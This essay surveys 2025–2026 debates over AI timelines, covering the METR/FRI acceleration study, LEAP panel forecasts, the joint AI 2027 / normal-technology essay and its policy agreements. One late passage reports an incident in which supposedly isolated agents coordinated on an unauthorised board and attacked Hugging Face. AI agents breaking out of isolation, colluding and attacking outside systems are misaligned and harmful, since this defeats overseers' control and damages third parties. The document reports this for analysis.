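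Narayanan's strongest criticism was that *AI 2027* might help cause the race it warned about by convincing governments that a rival was already racing. Kokotajlo said this was his greatest worry about the scenario. He had published it anyway because the companies were already aiming for the future it described and would make the argument about China themselves.

### What each format produced

A blogger who leans towards the normal-technology side complained in *On different worldviews* that the podcast did not leave enough time to discuss the cruxes. The transcript supports this. The opening question, whether AI is normal technology, took 25 of the 70 minutes. The hosts' image of a demon in Pandora's box took up more time, and Narayanan had to translate it into technical terms before he could respond. Late in the debate he said that most tasks were like writing, apart from a few areas "like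 AI research itself, which is a purely computational problem." For someone who expects an intelligence explosion, this exception may matter more than the general claim, because if AI research is more like chess, Narayanan's argument about the limits of intelligence doesn't apply where the explosion would start. Kokotajlo responded to the rest of what Narayanan had said, but nobody discussed the exception.

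The live format cleared up misunderstandings quickly. Narayanan thought that *AI 2027* described a millionfold speedup, and Kokotajlo corrected him at once. They also found that much of their disagreement over safety was about dates, and each roughly accepted the other's assessment under the other's timeline. Narayanan granted that if AI improved massively by 2027 and methods for controlling it did not, "we're in a bad place." Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic if superintelligence were another fifteen years away.

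In *Asterisk*, Cotra could keep asking about a single claim until Narayanan named evidence against it, and readers can still check his answers. Cotra asked most of the questions, however, and did not list observations that would make her expect slower progress. Neither conversation produced probabilities.

When the hosts of the Limitless Podcast asked about 2030, Narayanan predicted gradual automation, task by task, with a few occupations transformed but no large-scale replacement of workers. He expected faster upheaval in education, art and personal relationships. Kokotajlo, who had by then moved his expectations from 2027 towards 2028, thought that by 2030 there would probably be a network of automated mines, factories and chip plants able to keep growing without people. He could imagine the current wave of AI petering out before it automated its own research, and said that in that case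 he might agree with Narayanan. Narayanan and Kapoor then argued that a middle ground between the two worldviews was hard to find, but the two teams wrote a joint essay later that year.

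## The METR and Forecasting Research Institute study of AI research acceleration

In June 2025 Kokotajlo told Narayanan that he might come to agree with him if AI progress petered out before AI had automated its own research. Two months later METR reported on a pilot study it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute on a closely related question. The two organisations asked forecasters how likely a sharp acceleration of AI progress was, how it would affect the world, and which test results would change their forecasts. The main forecasts in the institute's 2022 tournament and 2023 collaboration had been about catastrophe, with faster AI research considered only as a possible step towards it.

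### What counts as a threefold acceleration

METR asked for the probability that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new model is trained with twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

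Two estimates from the earlier debates show how much growth this requires. Besiroglu said that the computing power used for training doubled every six months, and Erdil thought that better algorithms added about one doubling a year. That makes three doublings a year, or 18 in six years, a 260,000-fold increase. An acceleration in METR's sense would fit those 18 doublings into two years. If computing power kept growing at its usual pace, it would account for four of them, and algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast as usual to provide the other 14.

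The last period that counts is 2027 and 2028, so someone who expects an intelligence explosion in the 2030s should give a low probability. In *AI 2027*, overall progress is about five times as fast as normal by June 2027, which easily meets the condition.

It is also hard to say when two very different models have "the same performance". Researchers have often compared models by how well they predict text, but this misses the training methods behind reasoning models. METR's definition instead imagines a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge each model's economic value. Economic value is closer to what people care about, but people could still dispute whether an acceleration had happened.

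### The participants and their forecasts

Eight experts and ten superforecasters took part. METR invited the experts for their technical research in AI or their experience forecasting it. One had a doctorate in computer science, one a master's degree in a relevant field, and three others had done research in machine learning. The superforecasters had either finished in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA or been very accurate on a public forecasting site.

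Participants made forecasts, made them again assuming AI had achieved various results, and explained their reasoning in writing. METR calls the study a survey and reports no discussion between participants, so unlike in the 2023 collaboration, they had no chance to persuade each other.

The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. Both groups thought a marked acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. They thought improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

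METR also asked about four extreme events, which it used as signs that AI was transforming or destabilising society. They included a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Over the past century, energy consumption has doubled about every thirty years. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent.

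| Forecast | Experts or concerned group | Superforecasters or skeptics | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 (2025 pilot) | 20% | 8% | 1.5 |
| Each of the four extreme events (2025 pilot) | over 18% | under 0.5% | over 5.4 |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 3% | 0.38% | 3.0 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (end of 2023 collaboration) | 20% | 0.12% | 7.7 |

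The gap on acceleration is about a fifth as large as the final gap on catastrophe in 2023. That comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the organisers of the 2023 study chose people with extreme views. The first two rows are a fairer comparison because they come from the same 18 people, who disagreed far more about the effects an acceleration might have than about whether it would happen.

### Which results would move them

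According to the forecasts, the most informative result would be AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. If that happened, the median superforecaster would raise the chance of a threefold acceleration from 8 to 18 percent, and the median expert would raise it from 20 to 20.5 percent. The gap between them, measured in log odds, would shrink from 1.5 bits to 0.2.

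METR concluded that seeing whether AI becomes competitive at such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, but this is true only if AI succeeds. Under the averaging rule behind the 2023 crux scores, superforecasters who would raise their forecast after a success must lower it after a failure. If they gave success a one-in-four chance, failure would lower their forecast from 8 percent to (8 − 0.25 × 18) ÷ 0.75, or 4.7 percent. The experts would stay near 20 percent, so the gap would widen to 2.3 bits. Medians need not follow this rule exactly, but the direction is clear.

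Strangely, the experts hardly reacted. Perhaps those who expected an acceleration had already assumed that AI would do month-long research. The median of eight forecasts is also the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so it can stay the same even if several others change.

Neither group expected to learn much from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take people about a day. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced it because few tests measured how well AI does AI research, and none of those was both highly realistic and directly comparable with human performance. Many participants expected AI to exceed the best human scores by 2027 anyway. One wrote that developers would train for the test, even if unintentionally, so a high score would not necessarily mean that the skills transferred broadly. Another thought the tasks left out novelty and open-ended planning, which seemed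 important for greatly speeding up research.

If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the study's experts would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would remain much more skeptical. The 2023 skeptics were similarly unmoved by what alignment researchers might come to believe. A measured result, at least a positive one, seems more likely to bring these groups closer to agreement than an endorsement from one side's authorities.

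### What an acceleration would lead to

Both groups raised their forecasts of extreme events by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so the gap between them, measured in bits, stayed about the same. If both doubled their odds, for example, a forecast of 18 percent would become 30 percent and a forecast of 0.5 percent would become 1 percent.

In their written explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and they expected it to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant that, and they doubted that such AI would cause disasters or enormous changes in energy use, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about diffusion, which applies even if progress inside AI companies is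 very fast.

Some of the disagreement therefore comes from participants imagining different worlds under the same condition. METR had defined the acceleration numerically to prevent this, but it still found signs that participants understood the terms differently. It also warned that its medians were fragile, since participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Its experts, it added, did not represent AI experts in general.

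### A larger panel without debate

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) helps with the last of these problems. It has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public in regular waves since the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced LEAP, describes 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. Narayanan is a coauthor. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. The panelists answer questions without debating one another.

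An early version of the panel's question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The institute reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the predicted share of panelists and the chance of rapid progress are different quantities, because someone certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose that answer would also be certain that most would not. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the issue did not affect its major findings.

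In the wave of April and May 2026, the question about AGI avoided this problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. To qualify, an AI system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these results:

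- The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the probability at 80 percent.
- If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.
- If it happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

The expert panel gave an 80 percent chance that AGI ever arrives and a 50 percent chance that, if it does, it arrives by 2050. Together these imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Interpolating between the published figures suggests that the chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. This is close to Erdil's 2055 for AI that could do any remote job, and about thirty years later than the dates Kokotajlo has given. However, the panel's definition of AGI is demanding, and a majority of experts may take a while to acknowledge that AI has met it.

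### Forecasts that events soon overtook

The same wave included forecasts of METR's time horizon, here the length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes four times out of five. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That increase was about 85 percent of the growth the median expert expected by the end of the year.

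The experts' figure implied a doubling about every seven months, which matched METR's older trend rather than its later four-month one. Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight hours by 2028, while experts expected 2030 and the public 2037. Starting from Mythos, even the slower trend would reach eight hours in early 2027. One model's score may be unusually high by chance, but the expert forecast holds only if progress slows a great deal.

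The trend also gives a rough idea of when the pilot's most informative result might arrive. A month of work is about 170 hours, more than fifty times what Mythos managed. At one doubling every four months, AI would be able to do a month of work in spring 2028, near the end of the period METR asked about. Open-ended research is probably harder than the software tasks in METR's test, so this date is more likely too early than too late.

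An earlier wave, in November and December 2025, asked about AI research itself. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 percent of the problems in a hard programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The four leading models had previously solved one each, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2's five were only two more. Even so, the result came about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

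### Fast AI and a slow economy

Unlike the pilot, later waves of the panel defined fast progress. In the "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, while in the "slow" scenario it is only a capable assistant.

| Median expert forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10 percent of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
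| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In these figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the risk this century varies by a factor of about five with the speed of AI progress. In the same wave, held in May and June 2026, superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050, compared with the experts' 62 percent. The superforecasters' skepticism in the pilot thus seems to concern the scale of what AI could do more than whether it will do harm.

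The next wave, in June and July 2026, covered economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, under rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, compared with about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 10 percent or more. The panel seems more skeptical than even Clancy, who had given a 10 to 20 percent chance of explosive growth (about 20 percent a year), although the panel was forecasting a single year. Its forecasts also seem very different from those of the eight experts in the pilot.

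### Why a panel shows movement but not its cause

Panel members predicted in the first wave, and again nine months later, where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on the Technological Richter Scale. The scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The difference between the groups halved without any organised debate.

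Level 8 is Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, and more than half of these experts now considered it the most likely outcome, up from 38 percent. The result does not clearly favor their camp, because experts in the second survey also gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35 percent chance on average.

Surveying the same people at two dates removes the error caused by changes in who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that this kind of survey may help separate genuine changes of mind from noise. Some of the changes here may be noise, since 15 percent of participants rose by more than one level and 11 percent fell by more than one.

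Even a genuine change in the forecasts is hard to trace to a cause, because every panelist lived through the same new models, investment news and public arguments over those nine months, leaving no comparison group. Written explanations help, but people often cannot tell which of many things persuaded them. Forecasters could also make the same forecast for 2030 for opposite reasons. In the wave on AI research, some attributed high company valuations and the rapid building of data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenues without more staff. These two groups could react in opposite ways to the same news.

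To find out why forecasts change, organisers have to control what people learn between two forecasts. The institute came closer to this in a study of whether language models help people with laboratory work in biology. It collected forecasts, then showed respondents the results of a randomised trial and one another's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasts of biological risk then fell within a notably narrower range. Respondents saw both kinds of information, so they may have converged because of the trial results or because they wanted to be closer to the others. Giving the trial results to a randomly chosen half of respondents and the forecasts to the rest would separate the two explanations.

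## The joint essay by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They explained why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find, and announced that they were working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team. The statement came out two months later and lists eleven points on which the two teams agree, but it does not propose a position between their views.

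### Why a middle ground is hard to find

Narayanan and Kapoor think of a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, methods, predictions and ways of interpreting evidence that support one another. Someone who reads one sentence from the bundle with different assumptions will think the writer is clueless. Their example was Scott Alexander's reply to their prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts, so there was no reason to think that people were close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had not meant biological limits. They count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so better AI can also improve human performance. After reading Alexander's objection several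 times, they still could not tell where they disagreed with him.

Their answer makes the prediction harder to test. They had allowed the human forecasters "simple automated tools" without defining "simple". If the forecasters may consult the best AI available, they can always copy its answer, so AI alone will rarely beat them by much.

The *AI 2027* team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. They decline to say, as Narayanan did in his podcast debate with Kokotajlo, and point to Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like*. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. This record supports their doubts about social forecasts. It also supports Kokotajlo's judgment of how fast the technology improves, which matters more for an intelligence explosion.

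Interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange. They predict slow effects even if AI improves quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how much support they have.

The two camps disagree even about what current AI use shows. Enthusiasts say that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. They add that almost a year after OpenAI introduced its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. The American Medical Association found that 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 percent in 2023. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, each side becomes more certain of its own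 interpretation as more data arrive. They conclude that agreeing on policy matters more than agreeing on beliefs.

### How the essay came about

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automating AI research in July 2025. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and included Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher. They tried for two days (a day and a half, according to the organisers) to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, but to their surprise found none.

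Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on the workshop, and their account helps to explain the failure. They describe four ways in which the automation of AI research could go:

- Explosion: AI does a growing share of the work. The gain in productivity rises from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold, and researchers overcome each obstacle quickly because research has become so fast.
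- Fizzle: AI does a growing share of the work, but progress slows as in Eth and Davidson's fizzle, and AI's abilities level off early.
- Fixed bottleneck: AI takes over some activities, such as writing code and running experiments, but never others, such as devising new research programmes. The remaining activities set the pace.
- Expanding pie: whenever AI takes over an activity, people find that further progress needs a new kind of work that AI cannot yet do.

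All four begin with AI writing more of the code and research going a little faster. Each camp can also explain away evidence against it. When a model struggles with a mouse and keyboard, a skeptic sees limited intelligence, while someone who expects an explosion sees poor software that developers will soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, those who expect an explosion see acceleration, while skeptics think AI is using up the tasks that are easiest to describe and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

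The AI Futures Project lists earlier debates between some of the essay's co-authors: Kokotajlo and Kapoor, Kokotajlo and Narayanan, and Lifland and Kapoor. Carlini brought these four and Larsen together and wrote a first draft from his conversations with them at the workshop, at a conference called the Curve, and elsewhere. The others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

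*Asterisk* published the joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, on its blog on 12 November 2025. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) credit Carlini with the first draft, but he is not one of the five named authors. Neither are Alexander and Romeo Dean, who helped write *AI 2027*.

### Five shared forecasts

The first five agreements are forecasts:

1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. It will mostly serve as a tool and will not be able to work on its own for long periods, and industries will hand tasks over to it gradually.
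2. If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be a normal technology.
3. AI systems will match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. By 2027 or 2028 they may do so on every benchmark of ability in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
4. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. In early 2029 people will still do most work, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently. Even at the end of that year, none of the five would be very surprised if AI could not reliably book a flight.
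5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

Strong AGI here means AI that can learn, adapt, generalise, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people. It can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. The first two agreements follow largely from this definition. When ordinary AI takes over a task, the people who did it move to other tasks, which then limit the overall pace, as Clancy argued against Besiroglu. Strong AGI would be better than people at those tasks too, so people would have no tasks to move to. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, similarly thinks the whole debate depends on how capable AI is assumed to become. It is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left if AI one day covers the full range of human abilities, and that some will be left if it doesn't.

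The definition does not settle when strong AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if anyone develops and deploys it within ten years, the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful. The *AI 2027* team thinks it more likely than not that someone will. This is close to a dated bet, which the earlier conversations never produced.

The bet is lopsided, though, because strong AGI by 2035 would refute Narayanan and Kapoor, while its absence would be only weak evidence against Lifland's forecast, which had a median of 2035. It might also be hard to settle, because Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a joint property of an AI system and its environment, and they wrote in their guide that people won't necessarily know whether AGI exists even after someone has built it.

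The *AI 2027* team qualified the first agreement in a footnote. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up algorithmic progress tenfold by June 2027, six months before OpenBrain has an AI better than people at every cognitive task. In the joint essay, the same team agrees that research will accelerate "but not dramatically so" until strong AGI exists. The footnote reconciles the two statements by allowing that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if AI takes a long time to get from matching the best people at most jobs to matching them at nearly all. An intelligence explosion would probably begin in that period, so the exception covers much of what the two teams disagree about.

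Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland also gave their median dates for strong AGI:

| | Median when *AI 2027* came out, April 2025 | Median in the joint essay, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

Over seven months, all three had moved their forecast dates later by two to four years. They attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, so it is not evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor persuaded them. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since updated their forecasts again.

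Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median for strong AGI, but they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Strong AGI would leave few such jobs, so their median must be later than 2075, at least 40 years after Lifland's.

The word "probably" in the fourth agreement leaves room for the same gap. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it anytime soon. Someone who puts the chance of strong AGI before 2029 at 40 percent and someone who puts it at 1 percent could both sign the agreement, although their odds differ by a factor of 66.

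The overlap is reassuring for anyone planning for the next few years, but it makes the larger dispute harder to resolve. An outcome that both teams consider equally likely gives no evidence for either view. Before 2029, only a surprise could provide much evidence, such as the strong AGI in 2027 that the *AI 2027* team still considers plausible. The five co-authors seem aware of this problem, because they call for metrics that would show in advance which future is coming.

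### Six agreements on policy

The other six agreements concern policy. The five authors agree that nobody has solved AI alignment, and that evaluations often miss misaligned behaviour. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to develop controls that work even if alignment fails. They think current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. They also think developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should evaluate models during and after training. They want stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside safety researchers, and enough technical expertise in government to follow the industry.

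Both teams think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, because people benefit from it, learn its weaknesses and can use it to defend against cyberattacks. But they say they aren't recommending "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible."

The last and most surprising agreement is that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect an intelligence explosion, but they could easily agree to this because they favour transparency anyway. The agreement matters more to the *AI 2027* team, since in their scenario OpenBrain keeps its best AI to itself.

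None of the eleven agreements concerns slowing AI down, although a slowdown of a few months separates the good ending of *AI 2027* from the bad one. The question has since become more pressing. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The employees also claimed that their companies were close to fully automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their guide that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

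There has been little progress toward the transparency that the five asked for. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes public disclosure about AI development as minimal. According to Toner and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's transparency law for advanced AI reveal little about how far companies have automated their own research. They also warn that strict disclosure rules could backfire, because companies that now share information informally might give their lawyers more say over what to release. That concern is reasonable for private exchanges with officials, but those exchanges do not help outsiders who want to know whether a secret intelligence explosion is under way.

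### What the five left open

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company can build strong AGI in the lab, for example by making language models larger, because they think Narayanan's speed limit applies to it too. The *AI 2027* team sees current developments as signs that strong AGI is coming. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, sums up the issue by asking what would follow if AGI can't be developed in isolation from the real world.

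Toner and colleagues identify two things that would help answer this question. One is sample efficiency, or how few examples an AI needs to learn a new task. The other is how much progress in a field depends on serial experiments, where researchers need the result of one trial before they can design the next. If an AI that automates AI research learns quickly and can practise in simulations, it could soon transform other fields. If it needs large amounts of data or long series of trials in each field, governments would have some time to respond.

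A reader who commented on Asterisk's blog asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they thought it extremely unlikely that AI could learn to handle complex travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. Cotra had raised the same possibility in April. Theahura suggests overcoming the data shortage by paying people to record themselves doing a task, then training AI on the recordings. Barnett had suggested a similar approach to Erdil. Recordings would provide real-world experience before customers adopt anything, so they weaken the case for a speed limit. They would help less with work where the consequences of a mistake appear much later.

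Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that strong AGI could arrive slowly. They write that their framework might remain useful in that case, but they consider the end of such a path too distant to plan for. In *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that Narayanan had described a future in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI, and asked how anyone could call that normal. An AI like that sounds close to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor can call it normal only because they expect people to have decades to adapt.

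The two teams agree that benchmark scores exaggerate AI's usefulness, but disagree on how much. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they do not measure the ability people think they measure. An AI that fixes individual software faults better than any person may still be unable to replace a software engineer. The *AI 2027* team considers some benchmarks, including RE-Bench and HCAST (a set of software tasks from METR), important evidence about how close AI research is to automation.

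Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research from easiest to hardest: engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting a strategy. They knew of benchmarks for engineering and experiments but none for ideas or strategy. There is therefore plenty of benchmark evidence on the tasks that both teams expect AI to master, but none on the tasks they disagree about.

The teams disagree about control more than their shared policy suggests. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expected controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. The *AI 2027* team agrees that such controls will help with weaker systems but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so success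 at controlling today's AI would not persuade the team that control will keep working.

They also disagree about what would limit recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data, among other things, to hold it back. Narayanan's position on its consequences seems to have softened. In 2025 the publisher O'Reilly quoted him as saying that recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to the patterns of past technologies. In his July 2026 conference talk, he allowed that it might be, but argued that no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

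The reader on *Asterisk*'s blog also asked the *AI 2027* team whether AI would still be a normal technology if, by 2027, it automated 60 to 70 percent of the tasks in AI research but people still had to supply the creative ideas. If those tasks take 60 to 70 percent of the effort and the rest cannot go faster, research would speed up by a factor of at most 2.5 to 3.3. *AI 2027* has a multiplier of 3 in January 2027, so the reader's hypothetical and the scenario would look alike at that point. Whether they diverged after that would depend on whether AI learned to come up with the ideas.

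### The forecasts in late 2026

The forecast about benchmarks is coming true early. Kapoor and colleagues had named ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI can work out how unfamiliar environments operate, among the benchmarks that might saturate. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it reported that no AI scored above half a percent, while people could solve every environment. In September the foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent with its standard software and 99.9 percent with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. OpenAI claims that Astra saturates the test, but the foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models. The joint essay requires AI to match human experts, and only the higher score would meet that standard.

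Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, have become hard to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16 percent of the set, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only 84 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of benchmarks. Saturation itself favours neither team, because both predicted it.

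The forecast that AI will not work independently for long periods is in more doubt. METR estimated in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours half the time, and tasks that take about three hours 80 percent of the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Help Net Security reported in September that people at OpenAI still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and adds that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are self-reported, and more code does not mean proportionally more progress.

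The most striking example of AI working alone was an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, during a test of hacking ability. METR reported the following month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. "Mostly a tool" is a poor description of this behaviour. The incident also raises doubts about control, because isolation is among the simplest controls and OpenAI had strong reason to get it right. Narayanan and Kapoor could still blame poor isolation at one company.

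Evidence on scientific discovery is harder to judge. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it has not released, according to The Next Web. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Outsiders can check the Lean proofs, but not how much help the model had.

In September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If mathematics counts as science, the forecast that AI will not make independent discoveries by early 2029 already looks doubtful. The enzyme case gives little reason to abandon the forecast outside mathematics. This difference is consistent with Narayanan's argument that AI advances fastest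 where a computer can do the work and check it.

Everyday tasks have changed much less. An August 2026 opinion column in Business Standard, *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, cites a PwC survey of workers in which 14 percent used generative AI daily and 6 percent used agents. Low use is indirect evidence of unreliability, since people may also be slow to change their habits. Princeton's reliability tests are more direct and show modest improvement. Some OpenClaw users already let it book flights, but the joint essay's standard is a travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient departure but would not send a customer to London instead of Paris. No result in 2026 could contradict the forecast, because the five predicted only that failures at the end of 2029 would not surprise them.

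Some observers now doubt that strong AGI will take until 2029. The newsletter writer Zvi writes in *AI #195* that if trends continue and nobody slows down, superintelligent AI researchers or AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year.

### After the essay

Alexander later tried a more combative format, challenging the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined because such debates seemed confrontational and did little to find the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander agreed with that description but wrote that finding the truth had not been his aim. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonorable. They exchanged open letters instead, with no common draft or agreed list of questions.

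The five ended their essay by saying they were still working together on metrics that would distinguish the two futures they described. In April 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and many co-authors introduced CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on long, messy tasks.

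## Disputes over how well AI 2027 is holding up

*AI 2027* gives a date or a figure for almost every step, so readers can check it against events more closely than they can check Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Since June 2025, critics and the authors have argued about whether the numbers were well founded and how closely events have matched them. Much of the argument concerns AI R&D uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI researchers' work, because an intelligence explosion can begin only once that factor is large.

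### A curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal (2025). It covers one supplement to the scenario, which estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Lifland wrote the supplement with the researcher Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch.

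The simpler of its two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon, defined here as the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The forecast started at 15 minutes in 2025 and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a probability of about 40 percent to steady doubling at that rate and about 40 percent to accelerating growth, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before.

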